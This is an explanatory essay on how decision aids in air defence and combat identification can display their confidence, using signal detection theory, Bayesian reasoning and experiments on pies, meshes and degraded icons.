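# Showing a decision aid's confidence in numbers, graphics or words

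## What is a decision aid's confidence, and what must a display of it achieve?

A decision aid is a system that recommends an answer or an action to a person who makes the final decision. For example, an air defence operator may see a contact approaching fast on a radar screen. An aid compares the contact's speed, course and radio replies with stored patterns and labels it "hostile". The operator can accept the label or overrule it. The aid's confidence matters because "hostile" can mean near certainty or something not much better than a coin toss. Many aids can display how confident they are. Designers have tried percentages, pie charts, speckled patches, blurred symbols, traffic-light colours and phrases such as "likely", and researchers have been testing such displays since at least the 1980s.

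Air defence crews do get such decisions wrong. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait as an incoming anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar), and the crew shot the aircraft down. The operators had less than a minute to decide, according to FlightGlobal. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), returning jets had shown up on the ship's screens as "unknown", partly because the system that recognises friendly aircraft had malfunctioned. A better display of confidence might not have prevented either loss, since the Patriot unit was missing much of its communications equipment and the Gettysburg's watch team did not understand the plan for the jets'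 return. But the two cases illustrate the conditions in which people have to use these displays.

### Reliability and confidence in the single case

A decision aid's displayed confidence is its stated probability that its recommendation in the present case is correct, whereas its reliability is the share of its recommendations that are correct over many cases. Atoyan, Robert and Duquet (2011), in *Uncertainties in complex dynamic environments*, similarly distinguish a system's imperfect reliability from the uncertainty in one particular output, such as an identity estimate of 40% hostile and 60% friendly. Marusich, Files and colleagues, in *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, describe the distinction from the user's perspective. They want to move from asking how much to trust an AI to asking how much to rely on it in a particular situation,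 given what else the user knows.

Reliability can be a poor guide to the single case, especially when one kind of case is rare. For example, an aid might classify 100 contacts, 10 hostile and 90 friendly, and be right about 80% of each kind. It would label 8 of the hostile contacts and 18 of the friendly ones "hostile". Only 8 of those 26 labels (31%) would be correct, even though the aid's reliability is 80%.

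A confidence figure for each case can fix this if the figure is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the aid is right at that level of confidence. The table below compares two imaginary aids that each make 1,000 recommendations and get 800 right.

| Displayed confidence | Recommendations | Correct, aid A | Correct, aid B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 120 (60%) | 160 (80%) |
| 80% | 400 | 320 (80%) | 320 (80%) |
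| 90% | 400 | 360 (90%) | 320 (80%) |
| All | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 800 (80%) |

Aid A is calibrated. Aid B has the same reliability, but it is right more than 60% of the time when it displays 60% and less than 90% of the time when it displays 90%. An operator who acts on those figures will rely on it too little at 60% and too much at 90%. Calibration isn't enough, because a useful aid must also distinguish the cases it is more likely to get right from those it is less likely to get right. An aid that displayed 80% for every case, and was right 80% of the time, would be perfectly calibrated, but the operator would learn only its overall reliability from the display.

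### How confidence can reverse a decision

Suppose the operator has looked at the contact independently and thinks it is 70% likely to be friendly. The aid labels it "hostile". What should the operator now believe?

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, answers this most simply in odds: the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The operator's odds that the contact is hostile are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If hostile and friendly contacts were equally common to begin with, and the two judgments are independent, the combined odds are just the product of the two sets of odds. With the aid at 80% confidence:

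(0.3/0.7) × (0.8/0.2) = 1.71, which is a 63% chance that the contact is hostile.

With the aid at 60% confidence:

(0.3/0.7) × (0.6/0.4) = 0.64, which is a 39% chance.

Suppose an operator is 70% sure that a contact is friendly, but the aid labels it "hostile". If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the operator should treat the contact as hostile when the aid's confidence is above 70% and as friendly when it is below, because at 70% the aid and the operator are equally sure. An operator who sees only the label cannot tell whether the aid's confidence is above or below 70%.

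Both assumptions matter. If hostile contacts are rare, and both the operator and the aid have already allowed for that, the product counts the rarity twice and must be divided by the prior odds. Independence is harder to satisfy. An operator who reads the same radar track as the aid may share its errors, and their agreement is then weaker evidence than the product implies.

A person adds most when they know something the aid does not. *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems* (Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick, 1985) reports a small experiment for the US Army in which people had such knowledge. Untrained participants identified simulated aircraft as friendly or hostile from five imperfect cues. The computer used four of the cues, and participants had to work out the fifth. When few aircraft were approaching, every arrangement that let people take part beat the computer alone.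 When there were many, human involvement kept its full benefit only if the computer directed people to the aircraft on which its own cues were least informative. This used the aid's confidence to direct scarce human attention. The study was preliminary and the simulation simple.

### Hits, false alarms and the response criterion

Most of the measures in this field come from signal detection theory, which grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s. In the radar case, the "signal" is a hostile contact. Treating a hostile contact as hostile is a hit, and treating it as friendly is a miss. Treating a friendly contact as hostile is a false alarm, and treating it as friendly is a correct rejection.

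Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes the underlying model. All the evidence about a contact boils down to one number, which tends to be higher for hostile contacts than for friendly ones. The number varies from case to case, so the two bell curves overlap, and some friendly aircraft look more threatening than some hostile ones. Two quantities then describe the operator:

- Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in units of their common standard deviation. It measures how well the operator tells the two kinds of contact apart, whatever his or her leaning towards one answer.
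- The response criterion is the amount of evidence the operator demands before answering "hostile". A low criterion brings more hits and more false alarms.

Researchers calculate d′ from behaviour with the formula d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the bell curve. An operator with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2, as does one with 93% hits and 31% false alarms. The second operator says yes more readily but is no better at recognising aircraft, so a study that counted only hits would wrongly rate that operator as better.

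Where should the criterion be? That depends on how common each kind of contact is and on what each outcome is worth. The best criterion, stated as a likelihood ratio β*, is:

β* = [P(friend)/P(hostile)] × [(value of correct rejection + cost of false alarm)/(value of hit + cost of miss)]

The operator should answer "hostile" only when the evidence is at least β* times as probable from a hostile contact as from a friendly one. The best criterion on the evidence scale, measured from the midpoint between the two curves, is c* = ln β*/d′.

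If d′ is 2, there are nine friendly contacts for every hostile one, and the two kinds of mistake are equally serious, then β* is 9 and c* is 1.10. The operator should be very reluctant to answer "hostile", and will catch only 46% of hostile contacts while mistaking fewer than 2% of friendly ones. If the stakes on hostile contacts are instead nine times as high, because a miss could sink the ship, β* falls to 1 and c* to 0. Hits rise to 84%, but the operator now treats about one in six friendly contacts as hostile. Landy observes that airport baggage screeners and radiologists face the same conflict, with reason to set a low criterion because a miss is serious and a high one because bombs and tumours are rare, and that people choose their criterion poorly when one kind of case is much more common than the other.

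The aid's confidence enters the formula through the first bracket, because the aid's recommendation changes the operator's starting odds from those of contacts in general. For equal payoffs, Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, set β* to the probability that the contact is not a signal, given the aid's output, divided by the probability that it is. An operator with a d′ of 2 should lower the criterion to −0.20 after "hostile" at 60% confidence, to −0.69 at 80% and to −1.10 at 90%. An operator who knows only the average, 80%, will use −0.69 every time, and so will rely on the aid too much when its confidence is low and too little when it is high.

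### Following the aid when it is right

The same four outcomes can describe how the operator responds to the aid, with a correct recommendation as the "signal". Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, count accepting a correct recommendation as a hit and accepting a wrong one as a false alarm. Overruling a correct recommendation is a miss, and overruling a wrong one is a correct rejection. Their scheme has one more entry, for the person who rightly overrules the aid but then picks another wrong answer. This can happen only when there are more than two possible answers, such as friendly, hostile and unknown.

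Reliance means acting on the aid's recommendation, as shown by people's behaviour rather than their reported trust. Appropriate reliance means following the aid when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The distinction between sensitivity and criterion is as useful here as it was for the radar screen. A confidence display should make people more sensitive to the difference between correct and wrong advice. A display that makes them readier to accept every recommendation only shifts their criterion, so they follow more wrong advice as well as more correct advice. Chen and colleagues therefore do not expect a more informative display to always increase trust, since it should lower trust in an unreliable system.

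### The formats

Numbers are the most direct format, as in "hostile, 80%". A frequency format shows the same probability as a count, such as "8 out of 10" or ten dots with eight filled in. Some researchers have found that people reason better with counts than with probabilities, though Atoyan and colleagues cite a 1998 aircraft identification study in which probabilities worked better.

Charts show confidence as a length or an area. A bar gets longer as confidence rises. US Navy officers in a study from 2000 preferred bars for judging threats because they felt that numbers implied a false accuracy. A pie chart gives the more likely identity a larger slice, while a random mesh shows the proportion through a mix of small scattered elements, such as red and blue squares. Researchers have tested both pies and meshes with combat identification aids, which tell a soldier or operator whether a target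 is friendly, hostile or unknown.

In a degraded icon, the designer shows that an identity is doubtful by blurring the hostile symbol, blending it with the friendly one or making it transparent. Colour codes, such as a traffic light, have low specificity, meaning that they can show only a few distinct levels of confidence. Verbal likelihood terms are words or phrases that express a probability, such as "likely" or "almost certain", and leave the reader to infer the exact figure.

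Displays also differ in layout. An integrated display shows the recommendation and the confidence in one graphic, such as a blurred hostile symbol, while a separated display shows them in two places, perhaps as a label beside the contact and a percentage at the edge of the screen. Chen and colleagues repeat a suggestion that integrated graphics could reduce the operator's workload, which is plausible but needs testing.

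### Three steps at which a format can fail

The operator has to read the aid's level of confidence, combine it with the recommendation and then act on both.

The simplest failure is for the operator to misread the display. In the earlier example, an operator who mistakes an 80% mesh for a 60% one will put the chance that the contact is hostile at 39% instead of 63%, and will make the wrong decision despite reasoning correctly. The risk presumably grows when the operator only glances at the display.

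At the second step, the operator may read the level correctly but apply it to the wrong thing. "Friendly, 80%" means that the aid's probability of a hostile contact is 20%, but someone in a hurry could mistake a large number or a nearly full bar for a high level of threat. With a separated display on a crowded screen, the operator may also pair one contact's label with another contact's confidence. Practice may help with more than reading the level. Marusich and colleagues describe an experiment from 2024 in which people who had practised combining uncertain locations then did a related task, with a very different display, much faster but no more accurately than people without the practice.

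Even a perfectly legible format can still fail at the last step. In the earlier experiments that Bartlett and McCarley review, people moved their criterion in the direction of the aid's recommendation, but by less than the formula requires. In Bartlett and McCarley's own three experiments, participants judged whether blue or orange dominated in an image of random dots, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. The aid showed the strength of its evidence along with its answer in two of the experiments, and gave only the answer in the other. Performance was similar either way, though an aid that is wrong only 7 times in 100 leaves a confidence display little room to improve it. The participants' sensitivity fell well short of the statistical ideal, and came closest to the two least efficient of seven models of how a person and an aid might combine their judgments.

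## Should a combat identification aid show its reliability as a pie or a mesh?

A soldier on foot may have only a few seconds to decide whether a distant figure is an enemy. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) describes a combat identification aid that the US Army developed for this situation. The soldier points a rifle at the figure, and a laser on the weapon sends a coded signal. Friendly soldiers wear a transponder on the helmet, a small radio that recognises the code and replies automatically. The aid reports "friend" if it receives a valid reply and "unknown" if it doesn't.

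A "friend" report is unlikely to appear by accident, but an enemy might fake one, so the signals need encryption. "Unknown" is much less informative, because it means only that no valid reply arrived. The person could be an enemy, a civilian, an ally whose army doesn't use the system, or a friend with a broken transponder or a flat battery. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) points out that interrogation also needs a direct line of sight, and that dust and humidity can disrupt it.

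### What "unknown" is worth

How likely is an "unknown" figure to be hostile? Suppose that a share h of the figures a soldier meets are enemies, that the rest are friends, and that a share r of the friends have a transponder that answers. Enemies never answer. Then:

P(hostile, given "unknown") = h / [h + (1 − h)(1 − r)]

The denominator is everyone who fails to answer: all the enemies, plus the friends whose transponders don't work.

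| Share of figures that are hostile | 60% of friends answer | 90% of friends answer | 99% of friends answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 83% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 71% | 91% | 99% |
| 10% | 22% | 53% | 92% |

Kogler cites an estimate that the hardware itself is nearly 99% reliable, but expects less in the field, where soldiers lose parts, run out of power and fight beside allies without transponders. If one person in ten is hostile and the rest are friends, nine in ten of whom answer, someone marked "unknown" has about a 53% chance of being hostile. Civilians lower that chance further, since each one counts in the formula as a friend who never answers.

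So the correct pie for the same aid, working equally well, could be nearly full in one valley and a quarter full in the next. Somebody has to estimate h and r for the place and the day before any graphic can show the result. The graphic also won't show how good that estimate is, because a 60% slice looks the same whether it is based on good records or a guess. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* argues that automated identification should convey its ignorance as well as its uncertainty, and neither a pie nor a mesh has an obvious way to do that.

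### What people do with an imperfect aid

Researchers call it misuse when people rely on an automated aid too much, and disuse when they rely on it too little. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues looked for both in one experiment, reported in *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems* (2001). They showed 91 college students pictures of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, and asked whether a camouflaged soldier was present. The students worked with or without an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Misuse was more common than disuse even with the worst aid, which was only about 10 percentage points better than a coin toss. According to Kogler's summary, the students weren't especially sensitive to how reliable the aid was. Dzindolet and colleagues suggested possible reasons including too much trust in the aid and too little motivation, and called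 for a more realistic and stressful test.

In October and November 2002, Kogler tested a combat identification aid with live ammunition. Twelve military police soldiers fired M16 rifles at pop-up targets 75 to 200 metres away. Each target stayed up for three or four seconds, or until a soldier hit it. Each run had five friends, in standard US camouflage, and ten enemies, in tiger stripes. The soldiers pressed a switch on the rifle to interrogate a target and heard "friend" or "unknown" through a headset. They wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light.

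In some runs the soldiers had no aid. In others the aid recognised either all five friendly targets or only three, which Kogler calls 60% reliability. The soldiers knew before each run which condition applied. The table shows how many friendly targets they shot, summed from Kogler's counts for each soldier.

| Light through goggles | No aid | Aid recognises 3 of 5 friends | Aid recognises all friends |
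|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 of 60 | 9 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| 10% | 22 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| 2% | 41 of 60 | 17 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

Even the poor aid cut friendly fire by more than half without slowing the soldiers down. Interrogating a target took 1.9 seconds on average, but soldiers first fired at an enemy after 3.3 seconds with an aid and 3.4 without one, so they must have made up the time by deciding faster. They failed to engage about one enemy in ten, with no significant difference between conditions.

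Kogler nevertheless sees misuse in the middle column, because the soldiers said that in poor light they relied more on the aid than on their eyes, and they shot friends the aid had failed to recognise. But the counts suggest that "unknown" did fairly little extra harm. No soldier shot more than two friends in any of these runs, and the aid missed exactly two in each. If all the friends they shot were ones the aid had missed, they shot 9, 12 and 17 of the 24 such friends at each of the three light levels, or 38%, 50% and 71%. Without any aid they shot 33%, 37% and 68% of all friends. An unrecognised friend was therefore in slightly more danger than a friend facing a soldier with no aid, though with 24 cases at each level the difference could easily be chance. Nearly all the aid's benefit came from the targets it recognised.

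### How far should "unknown" move the criterion?

To judge whether a soldier relies on "unknown" too much, we can use the criterion formula from signal detection theory to calculate how much reliance would be right. Suppose that shooting a friend and sparing an enemy are equally bad, and that the soldier can tell friends from enemies by eye with a d′ of 1. This d′ is plausible for poor light, since Kogler's pooled counts without an aid correspond to a d′ of roughly 1.7 through the clearest goggles and 0.6 through the darkest.

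If "unknown" targets are hostile 80% of the time, the odds against a hostile target are 0.2/0.8, so β* is 0.25 and the best criterion is c* = (ln 0.25)/1 = −1.39. If they are hostile 60% of the time, β* is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, and c* is −0.41. The soldier should lean towards shooting in both cases, but much more strongly at 80%.

| | "Unknown" is hostile 80% of the time | "Unknown" is hostile 60% of the time |
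|---|---|---|
| Best criterion, c* | −1.39 | −0.41 |
| Enemies shot | 97% | 82% |
| Friends shot | 81% | 46% |
| Correct decisions | 81% | 71% |
| Correct decisions if the soldier shoots every "unknown" target | 80% | 60% |

In the last two rows, a soldier's own eyesight adds about one correct decision in a hundred at 80% reliability and more than ten in a hundred at 60%.

For a soldier who doesn't know which situation applies, one sensible compromise is the criterion that would be best at 70%, which is −0.85. Out of 100 "unknown" targets of which 60 are hostile, this soldier would shoot about 25 friends and miss 5 enemies, while a soldier who knew the situation would shoot 18 friends and miss 11 enemies. The total number of mistakes is almost the same. A reliability display can therefore prevent a fair number of friends from being shot with little effect on overall accuracy, so a study that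 measured only accuracy could easily miss its value.

These results depend on the payoffs. If shooting a friend is four times as bad as sparing an enemy, β* at 80% rises to 1 and c* to 0, and the soldier should favour neither response. Kogler's soldiers were told to shoot every enemy on sight and to minimise friendly casualties, but not how to weigh one against the other. In the runs with the poor aid, 10 of every 12 targets that failed to answer were enemies, so β* with equal payoffs would have been 0.2. A soldier who knew those proportions and followed the formula would have shot about 53%, 70% and 99% of the unrecognised friends at the three light levels. Kogler's soldiers shot a smaller share at every level. By that standard they relied on "unknown" too little, and Kogler's charge of misuse holds only if shooting a friend is considerably worse than missing an enemy, as most people would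 presumably say it is.

The criterion also shifts for reasons unrelated to the aid. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a report on a Canadian defence research project, describes an experiment in which 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village. When their briefing warned of a general threat, they shot slightly more friends and neutrals but were no better at identifying enemies.

Sensitivity also depends on circumstances. Bryant summarises another experiment in which some friends might carry a conspicuous feature that normally marked an enemy. Participants then shot more friends. When the enemies' features became uncertain instead, participants shot fewer enemies and about as many friends as before. Coalition warfare creates the first kind of confusion, since allies bring unfamiliar equipment. Allies may also lack the right transponders, so the aid can fail to identify the same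 people a soldier misidentifies by sight.

### Telling people how reliable the aid is

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, measured reliance by how far each person's criterion shifted between conditions. In Toronto, 24 participants did a simulated identification task without an aid and with aids of different reliability. Half of them learned how reliable each aid was. Bryant explains that comparing a person's actual criterion with the best one shows whether they are relying on the aid too much or too little. With the numbers above, someone who stayed at −0.5 when "unknown" was 80% reliable would be under-relying, and someone who went to −1 when it was 60% reliable would be over-relying.

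Participants who knew the reliability adjusted their criterion to it more appropriately than those who didn't, who had trouble estimating it from experience. This is unsurprising, because a person must see many "unknown" targets and learn what each one was to tell 60% reliability from 80%, and a soldier in the field may never learn what the targets were.

The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that questionnaires can predict how much people will rely on an aid. People who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and people who trusted it tended to rely on it, but belief and reliance had no strong direct correlation. In a second Toronto experiment, changing how the aid was activated and how it gave its answer affected people's trust but generally not their reliance. A designer who chose the version users said they trusted more could therefore have chosen one that made no difference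 to whom they shot.

One weakness of the criterion measure is that it depends on people sharing the experimenter's payoffs. Bryant and Smith had to rewrite their instructions after participants in pilot studies worried so much about shooting friends that they became overcautious. The new version said that enemies were on their way to attack an orphanage. Someone who hates the idea of shooting a friend will appear to under-rely on the aid, even if they understand it perfectly. Comparing the same person's criterion across reliability levels reduces this problem, because the dislike should be present at every level.

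Bryant and Smith's own results suggest that not every warning about an aid's faults has the same effect. In their first experiment, 24 people shot at simulated figures with no aid, with a rifle-mounted light that turned blue for a friend, or with a handheld map of friendly positions. Both aids were accurate, and both led people to shoot more enemies and fewer friends. In the second experiment, also with 24 people, the map ran ten seconds late for part of the time. Participants then shot many more friends and about as many enemies, and their criterion moved strongly towards shooting. (Bryant and Smith reverse the sign used above, so their positive values mean a readiness to shoot.) Telling participants about the delay made no measurable difference.

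Everyone did the block without a warning first, so habit may have weakened the warning's effect. The kind of information may also matter. Someone who learns that "unknown" is right 60% of the time knows how much to discount it, while someone who learns that a map is ten seconds old still has to work out where everybody has gone.

### The four displays

Wang and colleagues told people in advance how reliable the aid was. That works in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the reliability, but on patrol it could change whenever a unit moves into a village or meets an allied column. A display on the aid could show the current value with each answer.

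In *Beyond Identity*, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) tested four such displays: a pie chart and a random mesh, each in an integrated and a separated version. This let them test the effects of graphic and layout independently.

In Experiment 1, participants used the displays while engaging targets in a simulated combat environment. In Experiment 2, they briefly saw still scenes from the simulation and had to judge quickly from a single view, without moving or aiming.

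Participants relied on the aid more appropriately with the integrated displays than with the separated ones. Those who used the mesh were also better at telling friends from enemies than those who used the pie. In Experiment 2, however, the mesh had this advantage only at the lower reliability levels.

Bryant's project report gives the same two findings, but it appears to be an early account of this work, so the agreement is not a replication. The report describes one of the graphics, presumably the mesh, as an element that "degrades and dims" as reliability falls.

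When a target doesn't reply, the interrogator has no other evidence about it. Every "unknown" target under the same conditions therefore gets the same pie or mesh, whereas an aid that assesses each contact individually can give each its own confidence figure. The soldier can tell these "unknown" targets apart only by looking at them.

### Why an integrated display should help

The proximity compatibility principle, which Wickens and Carswell (1995) set out in *The Proximity Compatibility Principle*, predicts the gain from integration. Under this principle, a display should put two pieces of information close together if a task requires people to combine them, and keep them apart if people must concentrate on one and ignore the other. Closeness can mean being near each other on the screen, sharing a colour or, in the strongest case, being features of one object.

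A soldier has to combine "unknown" and "60%", because neither is useful for the decision without the other. With a separated display, the soldier has to remember the identity while looking elsewhere for the reliability. A soldier in a hurry can skip the second look and still have an answer that seems complete. An integrated display keeps the reliability in view whenever the soldier looks at the identity.

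The principle also predicts when integration should stop helping. If the aid reports "friend", a soldier can hold fire without considering the reliability of "unknown", so an elaborate graphic would only add clutter. A technician checking only the reliability setting might also prefer to see it separately.

But the experiment doesn't prove that the principle explains the result. Integration also saves an eye movement, which could be enough to matter when a target is about to disappear. Separating the two explanations would require testing a display that shows the identity and the reliability as two objects, close enough together to read in one glance. If that worked as well as the integrated graphic, the important factor would be the distance between them.

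### Why would a mesh improve sensitivity?

The mesh result is harder to explain because sensitivity improved. A pie and a mesh that both show 60% contain the same information, which concerns "unknown" targets in general. That information should help a soldier decide where to put the criterion, but it can't help anyone recognise a uniform.

The mesh may leave more time or attention for the target if people can take in its texture without looking closely but have to judge the angle of a pie slice. A mesh that looks faint or broken up when the aid is unreliable might also prompt them to look harder. Designers have had a similar hope for blurred and transparent radar icons.

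A second possibility is statistical. Someone who reads a pie inconsistently will set a strict criterion on one trial and a lax one on the next, even though the reliability is the same. The usual calculation of d′ can't distinguish this wavering from poor eyesight. If the criterion varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of s, measured in the same units as d′, then:

measured d′ = true d′/√(1 + s²)

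With a true d′ of 1 and an s of 0.75, the measured d′ is 0.8. So if the mesh only made people more consistent, their measured d′ would rise even though their true sensitivity hadn't changed. Designers would still benefit, since a steadier criterion means fewer mistakes. But the mesh's advantage would then be that it is easier to read, and a different graphic or a plain number might do even better.

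Both explanations are consistent with the limit found in Experiment 2. When "unknown" is highly reliable, a sensible person shoots at nearly everything that fails to answer and has little reason to study the target. The effect is also harder to measure. At 80% reliability the best strategy hits 97% of enemies, and a modest number of trials gives a poor estimate of d′ when the hit rate is that close to the ceiling. The mesh might therefore have helped at high reliability too, by an amount the experiment could not detect.

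If the advantage exists only at low reliability, that is where it's most useful, because the choice of display matters little when an aid is nearly always right. A designer choosing among these four displays has reason to pick the integrated mesh, though the evidence for integration is stronger than the evidence for the mesh. Theory predicted the effect of integration, and it appeared in the measure that a reliability display is meant to change. The mesh effect appeared in a measure that such a display shouldn't directly affect, and it shrank when the task changed.

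### One laboratory and one simulator

The Toronto experiments came from one research programme and used one simulator, IMMERSIVE, built from the commercial shooting game *Unreal Tournament*. Bryant, who managed the project, acknowledges that the simulator was not very realistic. In Bryant and Smith's version, the participant stood at a fixed point, figures walked into view one at a time, and a mouse click fired the rifle.

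Such a simulator is good for comparing displays, because everyone sees the same targets in the same light and only the graphic changes. Its results can't be used to estimate how many lives an integrated mesh would save. Fear, fatigue and a second target could all change how long a soldier looks at a display, and they might affect a pie and a mesh differently. A mesh of small elements also has to stay readable despite dust, glare and a shaking rifle, which a desktop monitor doesn't reproduce.

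The project planned a field evaluation of its models of how soldiers make these decisions. Bryant looked into collecting data at a military exercise in Florida in July 2008, but the exercise offered no direct measurements of the relevant decisions. The forward air controllers, who were key decision makers, were helping to run the event, so they produced no data. Organisers of other exercises were unwilling to rearrange their training for an experiment, and the project cancelled the evaluation.

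Kogler's live-fire study shows that a more realistic test is possible, at least with pop-up targets. It took twelve soldiers, four days and a simulated aid with two answers, and its safety rules allowed live ammunition. The same range could compare an integrated mesh with an integrated pie, a separated display and a spoken percentage, using enough friendly targets without transponders to measure the criterion properly. Two members of the Toronto group later worked with soldiers. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017) studied an aid that finds targets and is more likely to detect one kind than another. That is a different problem from how to draw the reliability of "unknown", so the case for the mesh still rests on the two 2011 experiments.

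## Can a blurred or transparent icon replace a number?

To degrade an icon, the designer alters the symbol for the aid's answer rather than adding a graphic such as a pie or a mesh. Chung and Wark (2016) call altering the symbol an intrinsic technique in *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support*, a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Extrinsic techniques add something to the picture, such as an arrow, an error bar or a chart.

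An intrinsic technique saves space, which matters on a radar screen with fifty contacts. It also gives the most integrated display possible. But it shows doubt by degrading the symbol that the operator has to recognise.

Blurring, one of three common ways to degrade a symbol, replaces each point with an average of the points around it. Averaging over a wider area removes more detail, starting with the finest. Two symbols that differ only in a small mark therefore start to look the same sooner than a circle and a diamond do.

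Blending lays the hostile and friendly symbols over each other. If the aid gives a probability p that the contact is hostile, the simplest version sets the brightness of each point to:

p × (hostile symbol) + (1 − p) × (friendly symbol)

At 80% the hostile symbol dominates, with a ghost of the friendly one behind it. At 50% the two are equally strong.

Transparency uses the same sum, with the background in place of the friendly symbol:

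a × (symbol) + (1 − a) ×

Here a is the opacity, from 0 for an invisible symbol to 1 for a solid one. A white symbol on a black screen keeps 30% of its contrast when a is 0.3. A transparent icon can therefore disappear, while some of a blended icon always stays visible.

### Two meanings of a faint missile

An icon's opacity could represent the aid's confidence in its best guess, whatever that guess is, or the probability of one particular identity, such as a missile. Icons made these two ways can look exactly alike.

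Suppose an object approaching a city could be a missile, a bird or a plane. The aid updates the probability of each as the object gets closer, and the icon's opacity equals whichever probability the designer chose to show.

| Missile / bird / plane | Best guess, solid | Best guess, faded | Missile probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 70% / 20% | Solid bird | Bird at 70% opacity | Missile at 10% opacity |
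| 30% / 45% / 25% | Solid bird | Bird at 45% opacity | Missile at 30% opacity |
| 45% / 35% / 20% | Solid missile | Missile at 45% opacity | Missile at 45% opacity |
| 90% / 7% / 3% | Solid missile | Missile at 90% opacity | Missile at 90% opacity |

When the missile probability is 30%, the best guess appears as a faded bird icon. The fading shows the viewer that the identification is uncertain, but not how likely each alternative is. If a bird is the most likely identity at 45%, the chance of a missile could be anywhere from 10% to 45%. With only two possible identities, this isn't a problem, because one probability determines the other.

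Once a missile is the likeliest identity, both kinds of fading produce the same icon, so the viewer can't tell which one the designer used. This becomes a problem when a missile appears at 30% opacity. If opacity shows the probability of a missile, the object is probably something else. But a viewer who thinks the icon shows the best guess, faded to indicate doubt, will conclude that a missile is the likeliest identity.

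The best-guess coding also leaves part of the scale unused. The most likely of three identities must have a probability of at least 33%, and the more likely of two at least 50%, so the faintest icons never appear. For two identities, a designer could stretch the scale so that an icon is invisible at 50% and solid at 100%. But a half-transparent missile would then mean 75%, and someone used to the original scale would read it as 50%.

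Blending avoids the confusion when there are two identities, because the icon shows both. A blend of three, such as a missile, a bird and a plane, would probably be unreadable.

### Radar contacts without the numbers

*Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task* (Finger and Bisantz, 2002) reports two studies of degraded and blended icons. In the first, participants were able to sort, order and rank icons from five sets, each meant to represent different levels of uncertainty. The second study used three of these sets.

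Ranking icons by confidence is easier than reading a percentage from one. A person who can put ten shades of grey in order may still not know which of them stands for 60%. An operator who wants to know which of several contacts is the most doubtful only needs to rank them. But if the operator is 70% sure that a contact is friendly and needs to know whether the aid's confidence in "hostile" is above or below 70%, ranking isn't enough, especially if that contact is the only one on the screen.

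The second study was closer to the operator's job. Participants had to decide whether contacts on a simulated radar screen were hostile or friendly, using the aid's probability estimates. The contacts appeared as degraded icons with the probabilities written out, as ordinary icons with the probabilities, or as degraded icons alone. People who had only the degraded icons did better than the others on some measures and equally well on the rest.

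Finger and Bisantz conclude that degraded images may be a viable alternative for showing uncertainty. That seems a fair and suitably modest reading. When a study compares three displays on several measures, one can come out ahead on a few by luck, and finding no difference on the others doesn't prove that the displays are equally good. Still, people without numbers didn't do clearly worse, as they should have if numbers were essential.

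More surprisingly, adding numbers to the same icons didn't help. Chung and Wark report that in a target identification task, people did worse with a graphic symbol plus a written confidence than with the symbol alone, and they suggest information overload as a possible reason. Chung and Wark draw on Finger and Bisantz's paper, so this may be the same result and shouldn't count as a second finding. Overload is plausible, since people have to read twenty percentages one by one, while a few pale symbols among solid ones might stand out at once. Many people also have trouble interpreting probabilities, according to a more recent paper, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*.

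Kirschenbaum, Schunn and Trickett (2014) instead argue that the degraded icons helped because the radar task is spatial and the icons showed uncertainty in a spatial form too. This argument is less convincing for a contact's identity than it would be for its position. A radar screen is spatial, but whether a contact is hostile isn't a question about where it is, and a blurred symbol doesn't show the answer as a place or a distance. The argument would fit a blurred patch around a submarine's estimated position much better.

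### The missile-defence game

Nine years later, *Comparing Uncertainty Visualizations for a Dynamic Decision-Making Task* (Bisantz, Cao and colleagues, 2011) compared the two meanings of a faint icon. Participants played a game in which missiles and harmless birds and planes moved towards a city. They had to decide whether to destroy each object before it arrived, with only uncertain information about what it was.

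The game had four display methods. Three are in the table above: a solid icon for the most likely identity, the same icon faded to show uncertainty, and a missile icon whose transparency showed the probability of a missile. The fourth let players switch between these three. The icons appeared with or without a written probability. A student's blog summary, *Comparing uncertainty visualizations* (2014), reports 24 players and a time of 5 to 20 seconds for each decision.

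Players did best when they could switch, and the written probabilities made little difference. (The blog reports that the numbers improved scores, but the summary by Bisantz and colleagues themselves is the better authority.)

One plausible reason switching helps is that the displays suit different questions. With missile probability, likely birds and planes almost vanish, so a player can scan the whole screen for threats. With the best guess, a player can check what a particular object probably is. Switching also creates a risk, because a player who forgets which display is on may misread a faint missile. That risk evidently didn't cancel the benefit in a game, but it could matter more to a tired crew.

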